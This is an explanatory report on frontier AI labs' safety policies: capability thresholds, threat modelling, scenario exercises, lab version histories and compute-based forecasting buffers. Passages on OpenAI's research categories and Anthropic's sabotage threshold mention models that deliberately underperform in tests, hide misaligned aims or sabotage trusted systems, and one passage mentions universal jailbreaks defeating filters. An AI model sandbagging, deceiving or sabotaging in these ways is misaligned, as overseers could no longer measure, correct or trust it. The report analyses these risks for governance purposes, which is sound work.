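# Internal scenario exercises and the capability thresholds of frontier AI labs

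## Safety policies that depend on imagining future models

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since 2023 they have been publishing frontier safety policies, which are rules for the most severe harms their models might cause, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it came up with the idea. Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have followed.

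Much of what these policies cover does not exist yet. To write one, a lab's staff have to picture what a future model might be able to do, who might misuse it and how soon. A scenario exercise is any organized attempt to think through a possible future like this. It can be a biologist's step-by-step account of an attack or a staged emergency with executives in the room. The quality of the rules depends a good deal on how well people inside a few companies imagine these futures.

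### One commitment in detail

Frontier safety policies rest on if-then commitments, promises of the form "if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place". Anthropic (2026), looking back on its own first version, explained the principle with an example from biology. If a model knew enough biology to assist in creating dangerous weapons, the company would bring in stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's controls.)

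The "if" half is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that calls for stronger protection once a model reaches it. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic technical background.

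The "then" half consists of safeguards, which reduce the risk from a model. For this threshold they include classifiers, AI models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and protects the model's weights from theft. It calls these safeguards ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, and activated them for the relevant models in May 2025, twenty months after the first version of the policy.

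A lab runs capability evaluations, which test whether a model has a given dangerous ability, to find out whether the "if" has come true. Someone still has to judge whether the results meet Anthropic's threshold, because the word "significantly" in it has no number attached.

Labs also differ on how severe a harm must be before it counts. OpenAI's first policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, defined catastrophic risk in a footnote as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the severe harm or death of many people. Anthropic's examples in 2026 were "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", which is a higher bar on most readings.

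### Why the rules come first

Anthropic describes its policy as an attempt to deal with dangers that are "not present at the time the policy is written" but could emerge quickly as AI advances. When its staff wrote the first version, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and each new ability had brought new risks.

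Safeguards take time to build, which is a reason to plan them before a danger appears, even though waiting would be simpler and would produce better-informed rules. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described its plans for the ASL-3 filters on its policy page while its teams were still developing them, and the filters went live seven months later. A lab that started such work only after a test came back positive would have to hold the model back for months or release it unprotected.

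OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and it also needs sufficient safeguards during development, so a lab cannot meet the development requirement by inspecting the finished model.

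Writing rules early also helps labs resist commercial pressure, because a rule that predates the product is harder to bend than one that staff negotiate in the week of a launch. Anthropic hoped that its policy would work as a "forcing function", making safeguards a condition of launch for a large and growing organization, and it concedes that safety work can be at "cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Labs can still bend these rules fairly easily, since they write their own policies, and all four of the labs named above have revised theirs.

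Safety policies written long before the models they cover tend to be vague. In 2023 Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, because its staff found it difficult to specify safeguards for models several generations away. OpenAI did describe a Critical level for cyberattack abilities. In August 2026 it found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level, and within days it announced a rewrite of the framework. Most of the old text dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The threshold worked as a warning, but OpenAI still judged that the framework needed replacing once a real model came close.

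### Four kinds of scenario exercise

People use "scenario" loosely for several activities, which differ in what goes in, who takes part and what comes out.

Threat modelling begins with a harm and works backwards to how it could come about. Specialists in the relevant field work with safety staff, drawing on knowledge of what an attacker would need and at which step most attempts fail. They produce a threat model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to a specific severe harm, and the threshold follows from it. The link is clearest in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, where thresholds depend on how far a model would contribute to carrying out threat scenarios that the company considers potentially catastrophic.

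OpenAI tracks an ability and sets thresholds for it only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what already exists, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In April 2025, biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met these criteria. Five other areas did not, including self-replication and deliberate underperformance in tests. OpenAI kept those five as research topics while it worked on threat models and evaluations for them.

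Capability forecasting is about timing. Researchers who train and test models use the results of earlier models and the plans for the next training run to estimate how close the next model will come to a threshold. In announcing its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) listed forecasting among the framework's purposes, alongside tracking, evaluating and protecting. Anthropic has been more modest. In its October 2024 policy revision, it asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's performance, because it considered the science of evaluation too immature for confident predictions about the margin a lab needs.

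Drills and tabletop games start with a made-up emergency and the procedure meant to handle it. Participants carry out the steps in a drill, while in a tabletop game they talk through their decisions together as an organizer feeds them events. The participants are the people who would have to act in a real emergency, from on-call engineers to the chief executive. They get practice and a list of what went wrong.

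Such a rehearsal could test a procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are paged. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. A rehearsal could help show whether a tired team would really stop an expensive training run at three in the morning, which can't be learned from reading the rule.

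Finally, drafters write example cases into the policy itself. They imagine a situation in which a draft rule's meaning is doubtful, or in which the company might not want to keep its promise, and put the answer in the text. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them. The 2023 policy already included an example case, in a clause Williams and Freund quote: Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor were scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

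Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a table that pairs scenarios with commitments. In one scenario, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It then promises to delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protection, again delaying if necessary. If a competitor only has one better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to adopt it but does not promise to delay. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether a scenario applies, which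 limits how far the promises can be relied on.

In practice the four kinds overlap. A tabletop game needs a threat model for its plot, and a forecast affects which threat models seem worth developing. Each can still fail separately. A lab might describe an attack accurately but misjudge its date by two years, or get both right and still have nobody who knows whom to call.

### The policies and their versions

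The dates below come mostly from the labs' own lists and announcements, including Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The description of Google DeepMind's latest change relies on a commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

| Lab and policy | Version | Date | Content or main change |
|---|---|---|---|
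| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy of its kind |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Capability thresholds separate from safeguards; new threshold for AI research |
| | 2.1 and 2.2 | 31 March and 14 May 2025 | Further thresholds; narrower scope for protection against insiders |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with company plans separate from advice to the industry |
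| | 3.1 to 3.4 | 2 April to 8 July 2026 | Four revisions, with new wording for two thresholds |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta | 18 December 2023 | First version |
| | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Two levels, High and Critical |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | "Critical Capability Levels" in four domains |
| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Measures against models that hide misaligned aims |
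| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Third version |
| | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Lower "tracked" levels that prompt earlier assessment; stronger security against misuse |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | 1.1 | 2025 | Thresholds based on threat scenarios |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2 | 8 April 2026 | Revision under a new name |

The last entry for each lab is its newest known version. Anthropic's 3.4 was current in mid-August 2026 and Google DeepMind's 3.1 in late July. OpenAI was still applying its Preparedness Framework on 3 September, when it released Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Anthropic changed its policy four times between April and July, so any of these policies could well have a newer version by December 2026.

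Some labs have separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules. The company described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic has a similar document.

### What the labs publish and what they keep to themselves

The labs publish their policies, and Anthropic attaches a log of changes, often with reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, gave a personal account of the thinking behind it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In October 2024 Anthropic listed ways it had fallen short of its own policy during the first year. For example, one round of evaluations finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Companies do not have to admit such things,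 so the admissions make the rest of the record somewhat more believable.

Records of the exercises themselves are much rarer. A published threshold is the result of a discussion, but it seldom shows who took part, which futures they considered and rejected, what probabilities they assigned or whether anyone objected. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed threat model for a biological weapon would help someone who wanted to build one. Anthropic promises to publish assessments of its models, called Risk Reports, every three to six months, and it redacts passages for reasons that include public safety and trade secrets. Outsiders cannot easily check which of these two reasons explains a given redaction.

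Access has also narrowed inside the company. Until July 2026, the policy gave all staff with regular clearance the unredacted reports. It now guarantees them to at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. The same revision requires Anthropic to disclose that a redaction exists. The policy requires independent review of a report only if it covers a model past the threshold for automated research and has significant redactions, although Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at other times. Williams and Freund, who came to view the 2026 policy fairly favourably, still concluded that its transparency depends largely on self-reporting.

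Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer covered nuclear and radiological weapons or mentioned cyber operations, though OpenAI still treated cybersecurity as one of its three main risks. The removal is *documented*, because anyone can compare version 3.0 with the earlier text. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. That explanation is *inferred*; it is a reasonable reading of the facts, but Anthropic's policy doesn't confirm it. It is *unknown* whether staff worked through a cyberattack scenario before they dropped the subject, or what they concluded if they did.

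The rest of this report uses the three labels in these senses. A claim is documented if a published text or a named report supports it, but that support doesn't prove the claim. For example, when a lab explains why it moved a threshold, it is documented that the lab gave that explanation, but a claim about its true reason may still be an inference.

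## From an imagined catastrophe to a written threshold

To set a capability threshold, a lab's staff name a harm and work out how somebody could cause it. They look for the step that stops people now, then describe the ability a model would need to remove that obstacle. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is a useful example because four footnotes to its current wording preserve much of the reasoning behind it.

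### One threshold, step by step

This threshold, in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, concerns a new kind of weapon that could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic did not write it for smaller attacks with known weapons, such as one that kills fifty people with a familiar poison.

The route needs an attacker and a sequence of stages. Anthropic imagines a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes. The team would have to design the agent, check that it works, put it into a usable form and spread it. Failure at any stage can end the attempt, so a model that helps with three stages but leaves the team stuck at the fourth has not changed much.

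Anthropic believes a shortage of people stops such a team today. The team has money and competent scientists, but to get through the whole sequence it would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists, most of whom would presumably refuse. A footnote gives "hundreds" as an example of that number.

A model therefore crosses the threshold when it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise, so that the team could manage everything from design to deployment without the specialist. Anthropic's baseline is the same team with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a similar baseline for biology, the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters because if a lab compared each new model with the one before it, the extra help would look small every time, and the threshold could stay uncrossed while the total help grew very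 large.

A different attacker leads to a different threshold. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. They are far more numerous, and they lack ordinary competence as well as rare expertise, so a model meets the threshold if it "significantly" helps them.

The threat model also affects which attackers the safeguards have to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from known weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they would be more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the model's filters, than through stolen weights. On this reasoning, the few employees capable of theft made little difference to the risk. The argument is coherent, but the change also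 spared Anthropic some difficult security work in the month the standard took effect.

For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect its models well enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to break the filters or steal the weights. Anthropic itself promises only to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses of its own models, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and give policymakers advice on early detection.

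### If the barrier is the wrong one

The third step, finding what stops people, carries most of the weight, and it is also where outsiders have disagreed with the labs.

Anthropic's current wording dates from 26 May 2026. The February version set the threshold at models that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Under the May revision, a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to replace an expert, not just help. Anthropic's stated reason was that the new version would "better track the threat model of concern".

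The change had practical consequences within three months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant attackers, but found that they did not meet the new threshold. They might not have met the old one either, because it required worse damage, but "significant uplift" is very close to the language Anthropic had removed.

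The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the revised threshold covers only the replacement of scarce expertise and leaves out other ways a model could help. For example, a model might let a merely good specialist work much faster, or help several specialists combine what they know, without replacing any world-leading scientist. Anthropic's testing may be broader than the threshold's wording. MCNAIR, which externally reviewed the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, describes it as covering whether the model can replace expert researchers or "meaningfully accelerate" them. If so, the tests meet part of the objection, although the threshold as written does not.

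Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, question a related assumption. Many safety assessments treat tacit knowledge, the skill people gain at the laboratory bench and can't easily get from reading, as a barrier that protects the public. Brent and McKelvey doubt that it protects much, and they warn that relying on it may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who successfully carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Copying a known synthesis is very different from designing a new pathogen, so this example counts more against thresholds for known weapons than against the one for novel weapons. The general worry applies to both, because a lab that has misidentified the barrier will test for an ability that attackers don't need, and its results will look reassuring.

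Anthropic has also set a threshold without working out how the capability would lead to catastrophe. In 2023 it decided that a model able to copy itself and adapt without human help would need stronger safeguards. A year later it changed this threshold to a "checkpoint" that triggers further testing and faster preparation. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while its staff learned more about the threats, and that the ability, at the level first considered, did not require ASL-3. Such a placeholder is defensible when the alternative is no rule, but readers of the 2023 policy had little way to tell which thresholds were placeholders and which rested on analysis.

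### Covering the routes nobody has traced

A threshold derived this way covers the routes its drafters had in mind. A lab also needs some reason to believe that its thresholds together cover most of the routes that matter.

OpenAI attempted this in December 2023 with four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It said it had arrived at them by searching for the minimal set of "tripwires" required for any catastrophic scenario "we could reasonably envision". There may be thousands of possible catastrophes, but if each requires a model that is very good at one of these four things, a lab that tests for all four will get a warning of each catastrophe. OpenAI included other worrying abilities in these categories where it could, testing deception under persuasion and self-replication under autonomy.

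Each category had four levels, from low to critical, with a rationale for each, which is more reasoning than labs usually publish. For biological and other weapons, a model that helped existing experts make a known threat counted only as medium, because experts already have the knowledge and would be risking their reputations. A model that helped someone who had taken an introductory undergraduate biology course make such a threat counted as high, because it would greatly increase the number of people who could try.

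The weak point is the phrase "reasonably envision". OpenAI conceded that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and that its levels were speculative. It also said it had grouped risks partly for operational efficiency and to keep the list compact. To address the gaps, it planned to search continually for "unknown unknowns". The Preparedness team, which ran the tests, would watch for new kinds of risk and make the case for adding them to the Safety Advisory Group, a body drawn from across the company. The sample scorecard had a row for unknown unknowns with "low" as a placeholder, but it is hard to see how anyone could have given that row a real rating.

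Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a similar method. The company's staff analyse the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. They then define each critical capability level as the minimal set of abilities a model needs to cause that harm. They draw on internal lists of risks, their own experts and outside research. They have written specific scenarios for each of four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research together with misalignment. The company builds its tests around those scenarios.

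If a model reaches none of the listed levels, Google DeepMind will deem its risk acceptable for further development and deployment because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the risk scenarios. This reasoning holds for the "foreseeable" paths to harm that its staff have analysed, but a model that is dangerous by some other path would pass. The company is still looking for new risk domains, and in April 2026 it added the lower "tracked" levels for two of the four domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

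Meta first names the catastrophes it wants to prevent, then works out the threat scenarios on which its thresholds depend, in exercises that include outside experts. Starting with outcomes helps because a lab that starts with its models' abilities may consider only the harms those abilities bring to mind. The approach still depends on imagination, since somebody has to think of the outcomes.

### Asking the public

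When OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in autumn 2023, it also invited the public to suggest "less obvious" catastrophic misuses of its models. Up to ten of the best entries would each earn $25,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models, and the company would look for people to hire among the top contenders.

Hundreds of entries arrived in half a dozen languages. The team graded them for technical rigour, uniqueness, scale of potential damage and clarity. It favoured entries that came with a proof of concept and explained why AI made the attack easier, which is roughly the argument a threat model needs. The published winners included proposals to set off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, work out classified information, block access to medical care, tamper with a patient's dosage, and cause plane crashes by interfering with radio frequencies.

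About 70 per cent of the entrants, however, stressed persuasion, describing models that would help malicious people radicalise others online, polarise a society or influence its politics. None of the nine winning titles that OpenAI listed is about political persuasion, which is not surprising in a contest that rewarded uniqueness. The 70 per cent figure is not good evidence of how dangerous persuasion is, because the entrants were volunteers and the announcement inviting them had put "individualized persuasion" first in its list of risks.

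OpenAI said the exercise had raised new types of risk that would improve its testing. How it changed the tests is unknown. It did not visibly widen the policy, since all three areas that OpenAI tracked from 2025 were already in the 2023 text in some form. By then OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, the most popular topic among entrants.

### Five criteria and what they removed

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the search for tripwires with a filter, its five criteria for tracking an ability. Their exact terms decide what stays on the list:

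1. **Plausible.** Staff can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** A plausible threat model ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021 without frontier AI.
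5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it from running its course.

Four of these criteria describe the danger, while "measurable" describes the state of testing. A harm can therefore meet the other four and still be left off the list because nobody has yet built a good test for the ability behind it.

For example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked list to a new list of "research categories", and gave two reasons. First, basic design information is public, but a working weapon also takes fissile material, which a language model can't supply, along with specialised equipment and a great deal of classified expertise. Second, OpenAI cannot fully study the subject outside a classified setting. Only the first reason offers the public some comfort, because the risk is the same size whether or not OpenAI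 has clearance to measure it.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It noted that it already prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views and investigates influence operations. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws and technical standards for showing where content came from. It also said that persuasion did not meet its criteria, but did not specify which one it failed. The most likely are severity and speed, though this is an inference, based on the fact that propaganda usually does its damage gradually and through many people.

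Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that persuasion needs a response from society, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He quoted OpenAI's 2023 definition of its Critical level, a model persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI had then called such a model a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. They disagree partly because OpenAI's reasons fit the persuasion that existing models can manage, which is a problem of scale and can be monitored while people use the products, whereas Mowshowitz was concerned with an ability that might arrive later. His argument is stronger on that point, since a framework for future models seems the natural place to address such an ability.

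The resulting lists differ a good deal from one lab to the next.

| Danger | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Covered | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category | Covered | No threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Covered | No threshold |
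| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Outside the framework | Covered | No threshold |
| Models that deceive or sabotage | Deception tested under persuasion | Research category | Tracked level for stealth | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Part of autonomy | Tracked | Covered | Threshold |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both set capability thresholds by starting from paths to severe harm, but by 2026 they disagreed about manipulation and nuclear weapons. Both face the same world, so at least some of the difference must come from how they filter those paths.

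A filter like OpenAI's favours dangers that somebody has already named and knows how to test. There is still a fair case for it, because a threshold that nobody can test for will never trigger safeguards. OpenAI says its high bar is meant to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. Its other safety work is meant to deal with the rest.

OpenAI uses research categories for dangers that do not meet the criteria for tracking, though persuasion did not become one. It promises to share summaries of its work on these categories where feasible, and the Safety Advisory Group can recommend making one a tracked category. Some already affect testing and safeguards. If a model may be "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly in tests, testers should find a way around this or assume a cautious upper estimate of its ability. If a model has reached a High or Critical threshold in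 a tracked area and can also carry out long plans without human direction, OpenAI may require a separate report on safeguards against misalignment. But a research category has no capability threshold of its own, so a worrying result there does not automatically hold back a release.

Anthropic has made the opposite choice from OpenAI on sabotage by AI systems. Its threshold applies once it is "plausible" that a widely trusted system with access to sensitive assets could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic asks for a strong argument rather than a test that could show this, and it acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. This keeps sabotage on its list of dangers, whereas OpenAI's approach can miss a danger because no test for it exists. But Anthropic's approach can let a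 weak argument through, and the company acknowledges that ideas of a good risk assessment may differ greatly between companies. That risk seems better to accept when the danger might itself corrupt the tests, provided that someone outside the company reads the argument.

### Scenarios and timelines under the EU Code

European rules now require some of this work. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to identify their models' systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, and to develop scenarios for how each could come about. If they define risk tiers by what a model can do, much as the labs' own thresholds do, they must also estimate when they expect to have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached. METR (2025) published a template for companies, based mainly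 on this chapter, that includes a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

The Code also limits how much a lab can filter out, because it names risks that every signatory has to consider. One of them, harmful manipulation, returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary for the Code. But having to consider manipulation did not lead OpenAI to write a usable threshold for it. The company calls its approach "exploratory", sets no tiers, and maintains that monitoring after release works better against many of these risks than testing beforehand.

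OpenAI's definition of severe harm in this document includes any single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far below the thousands of deaths in its Preparedness Framework. Yet the document's second biological tier has almost the same wording as the framework's High threshold, which covers meaningful help that enables novices with a basic technical background to create known threats. If OpenAI had derived the tier from the smaller harm, the two would probably differ more. It may have concluded that the same ability is the critical one in both cases, or it may have reused its existing definition.

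OpenAI describes "structured processes" for developing risk scenarios and threat models, but it does not publish the scenarios, and its summary has no section on timelines. If OpenAI has estimated when it will reach the next tiers, the estimates are presumably in the full document, where outsiders cannot compare them with what happens.

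## Forecasts, safety buffers and lead time

Once a lab has written a threshold, its staff need to estimate roughly when a model will cross it, because safeguards such as Anthropic's misuse filters take months to build. Labs therefore try to get an early warning, and lead time is the gap between that warning and the danger. OpenAI used the phrase in its 2023 framework, where it wrote that measures such as hardening security "require adequate lead time to implement". Mądry (2023) made the same point to a US Senate forum that month in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, promising to forecast how risks would progress so that the company could develop protections ahead of time.

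To work out its lead time, a lab has to estimate how much further its models must improve before they become dangerous, and how fast they are improving. Both estimates need a unit of progress.

### Effective compute

Anthropic and OpenAI both chose effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a lab trains a new model with twice the computation of its last one, using a method that gets twice as much out of each unit, effective compute grows fourfold. In the definition Anthropic was using by 2025, a K-fold increase means the new model does as well on relevant tasks as the old one would have with K times the training computation.

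In 2023 Anthropic planned to track this through measures such as a model's error in predicting unseen text. Later it planned to use a weighted mix of data more closely related to its capability thresholds, including coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the measure altogether.

The later definition covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It leaves out the gains made afterwards, when staff fine-tune the model, connect it to tools and find better ways to prompt it. Anthropic had no metric for those gains, so it used the number of months elapsed instead.

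### Two early designs

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic intended never to train a model whose risks it was not ready to handle. This is hard because properly testing a partly trained model can take a long time. Testers may have to fine-tune the model first, and if training continues while they work, the model could become dangerous before they finish.

Anthropic responded with a safety buffer, a margin between the capability level that triggers a warning and the level thought to be dangerous. It aimed for tests that would give that warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the level thought to be dangerous. It would test at every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

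The safety buffer had to be larger than the interval between tests. Otherwise, a model could pass one test and reach a dangerous level before the next. Suppose the dangerous level is 600 units of effective compute and the buffer is sixfold, so the alarm is set at 100. If tests occur at every fourfold increase, the worst case is a model that passes at 99 units and is next tested at 396. That test sets off the alarm, leaving the lab about a 1.5-fold increase (six divided by four) before the dangerous level.

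If a model triggered the warning test and the protections were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, staff could write a new test, but they had to update the policy, with the board's approval, before training resumed. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, they would lock down its weights immediately, and the chief executive and the head of security would help decide whether to delete them.

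Anthropic also promised to make internal forecasts before each training run, including the likelihood of reaching the next safety level. The forecasts were for executives and the board and did not commit the company to any action.

OpenAI's 2023 framework gave forecasts more binding consequences. Several duties applied once the company had reached a risk level or was "forecasted to reach" it. For example, if OpenAI forecast High risk in any category, it had to harden its security by the time a model reached that level. The framework set no numerical buffer, but called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred.

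In one of the framework's hypothetical examples, the preparedness team discovers a much more effective prompting technique. Its updated estimates suggest that cyber risk will reach the Critical level within six months, when a new model finishes training. The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive accept the forecast, and OpenAI stops developing that model until protections are in place, even though no model has done anything dangerous yet.

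A forecast like this can give a lab more time than a buffer, because staff can make it before the model exists. But OpenAI did not say how confident staff had to be in a forecast for it to count, and in the example everyone agrees. In practice, people with a product to launch would have good reason to question a forecast that stopped their training run.

### Turning multiples into months

If effective compute grows *g*-fold each year, it grows by a factor of *g* to the power *t* in *t* years. Setting that equal to a multiple *m* and solving for time gives:

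*t* = ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *t* is in years. At ninefold annual growth, a fourfold step takes 1.386 / 2.197 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. A sixfold step takes about 9.8 months.

The ninefold rate is an illustrative figure from a footnote in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, not a measurement. It multiplies a threefold increase in computation by a threefold increase in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic used it to explain what doubling the rate of progress would mean. Two years of progress would fit into one, so annual growth would be nine times nine, or 81-fold. The logarithm of 81 is twice that of nine, so every length of time in the calculation halves.

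Anthropic's May 2025 policy estimated that the real rate of growth averaged roughly 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. It multiplied 4.2 for computation by 2.8 for algorithms and by an informal guess of 3 for improvements after pretraining. Without the guess, the figure is about 11.8-fold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites similar research, in which computation grows about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months. Those rates combine to about 11.3-fold a year.

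The table gives the time in months for four steps: the 1.5-fold remainder in Anthropic's worst case, OpenAI's doubling, Anthropic's testing interval and Anthropic's full buffer.

| Annual growth | Source of the rate | 1.5-fold | Twofold | Fourfold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | Anthropic's illustration | 2.2 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 11.8-fold | Anthropic's estimate, pretraining only | 2.0 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
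| 35-fold | Anthropic's estimate, all gains | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 81-fold | Anthropic's illustration at double speed | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Anthropic launched its filters seven months after planning them. The full sixfold buffer covers that period at the two slower rates but not at the two faster ones, and what remains of it in the worst case falls far short at all four rates. More frequent tests would improve the worst case, which is presumably one reason for the additional three-month rule.

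Anthropic's stated purpose for the buffer was to let training continue safely while staff ran their tests. The buffer was not designed to cover the time needed to build safeguards, which had to come from an earlier forecast or from the promise to pause. A lab that stops training can take as long as it needs, so a short lead time isn't necessarily a safety problem. But it makes a long, expensive pause more likely, and a company finds a promise to pause hardest to keep when the pause is long and expensive.

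Annual averages also don't show how computation grows within a single training run. It builds up at a fairly steady daily rate, so the last fourfold increase takes three quarters of the run. In a four-month run, that is three months, and the last 1.5-fold increase takes about 40 days. If effective compute rises in proportion to the computation spent, as these figures assume, a lab has less time once a large run is under way than most of the table suggests.

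### Dropping the number

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold interval, lengthened the time limit from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer. It said that testing every three months had led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over better methods. It also concluded that the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure for the buffer.

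The drawback of the first change is that it doubled the longest gap between full tests to six months at the slower rates. Under the old rule, the three-month limit came before the fourfold step at every rate in the table. A good test held late may be more useful than a shallow one held on time, so whether the change was a mistake depends on how poor the hurried tests were, which outsiders can't judge.

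The case for dropping the buffer is stronger. To set an alarm six times below the dangerous level, a lab has to know where that level is. Nobody had yet built a model that reached it, so the sixfold figure was less precise than it looked.

Anthropic replaced the number with a requirement that staff show a model was unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available techniques for improving a finished model. If they could not show this, the company would act as though the model had crossed one. Anthropic expected there might be long periods when staff could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule it out.

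This works as a buffer of unstated size. The less the tests can rule out, the sooner the stronger protections apply, so poor tests lead to more caution, at least if the people judging them are honest about their flaws. But critics have no figure to hold the company to.

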